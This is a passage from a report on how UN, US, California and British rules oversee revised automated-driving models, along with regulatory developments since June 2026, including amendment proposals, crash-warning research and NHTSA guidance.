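| UN Regulation No. 185 | An approval authority audits the manufacturer and assesses its safety case | The authority, if the manufacturer finds that the change affects the approval |
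| US federal law | None | NHTSA, if it opens an investigation |
| California permits | The DMV reviews the application | The DMV, if the company wants new driving conditions or the DMV steps in after a problem |
| Britain's 2024 Act | The government authorises the vehicle | The government, using its powers over authorised vehicles |

None of these regimes guarantees that an outsider examines every important revision. Under the UN rules, as under FDA's predetermined change control plans, the manufacturer decides, through its own impact analysis, whether a change needs fresh approval. Under US law, the check can come very late. NHTSA opened its query into Waymo's remedy eleven months after the recall. An authority may also lack the staff to examine a new safety case for a learned system. When Switzerland asked about the competencies that Regulation No. 185 requires of approval authorities,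 Britain replied that the requirement applies only to the authority that grants an approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Countries that accept that approval may therefore rely entirely on experts elsewhere.

### Changes since June 2026

Work on the UN rules has continued since the vote. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, calls them the beginning of an evolving framework. Much is still unsettled, according to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs. A workshop on implementing the rules first met on 15 October, and a working group has until January 2029 to draft amendments. In October, the European Commission proposed changes to the sections on safety management and in-service reporting. Britain listed requirements that lack instructions for assessing them.

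Two other proposals particularly affect revised models. The Netherlands suggested that authorities could audit how a manufacturer manages its AI instead of approving each updated model again. This would suit fleets whose models change every few weeks, but it would give outsiders one fewer chance to find mistakes. Japan raised concerns about systems that use one AI model for the whole driving task, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or trace its cause.

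The European Commission also presented research on early warnings. On data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. The data come from human drivers, so the measure still needs to be validated for automated driving.

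In the United States, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving in July and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. The new guidance may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment.

The guidance on the UN rules is due for adoption in March 2027, so Regulation No. 185 could be in force for about two months without it. The rules also leave remote assistance for the next phase of work. Until then, a manufacturer will have to decide how thoroughly its safety case deals with mistakes by remote agents, such as wrongly answering "No" to a question about a school bus.
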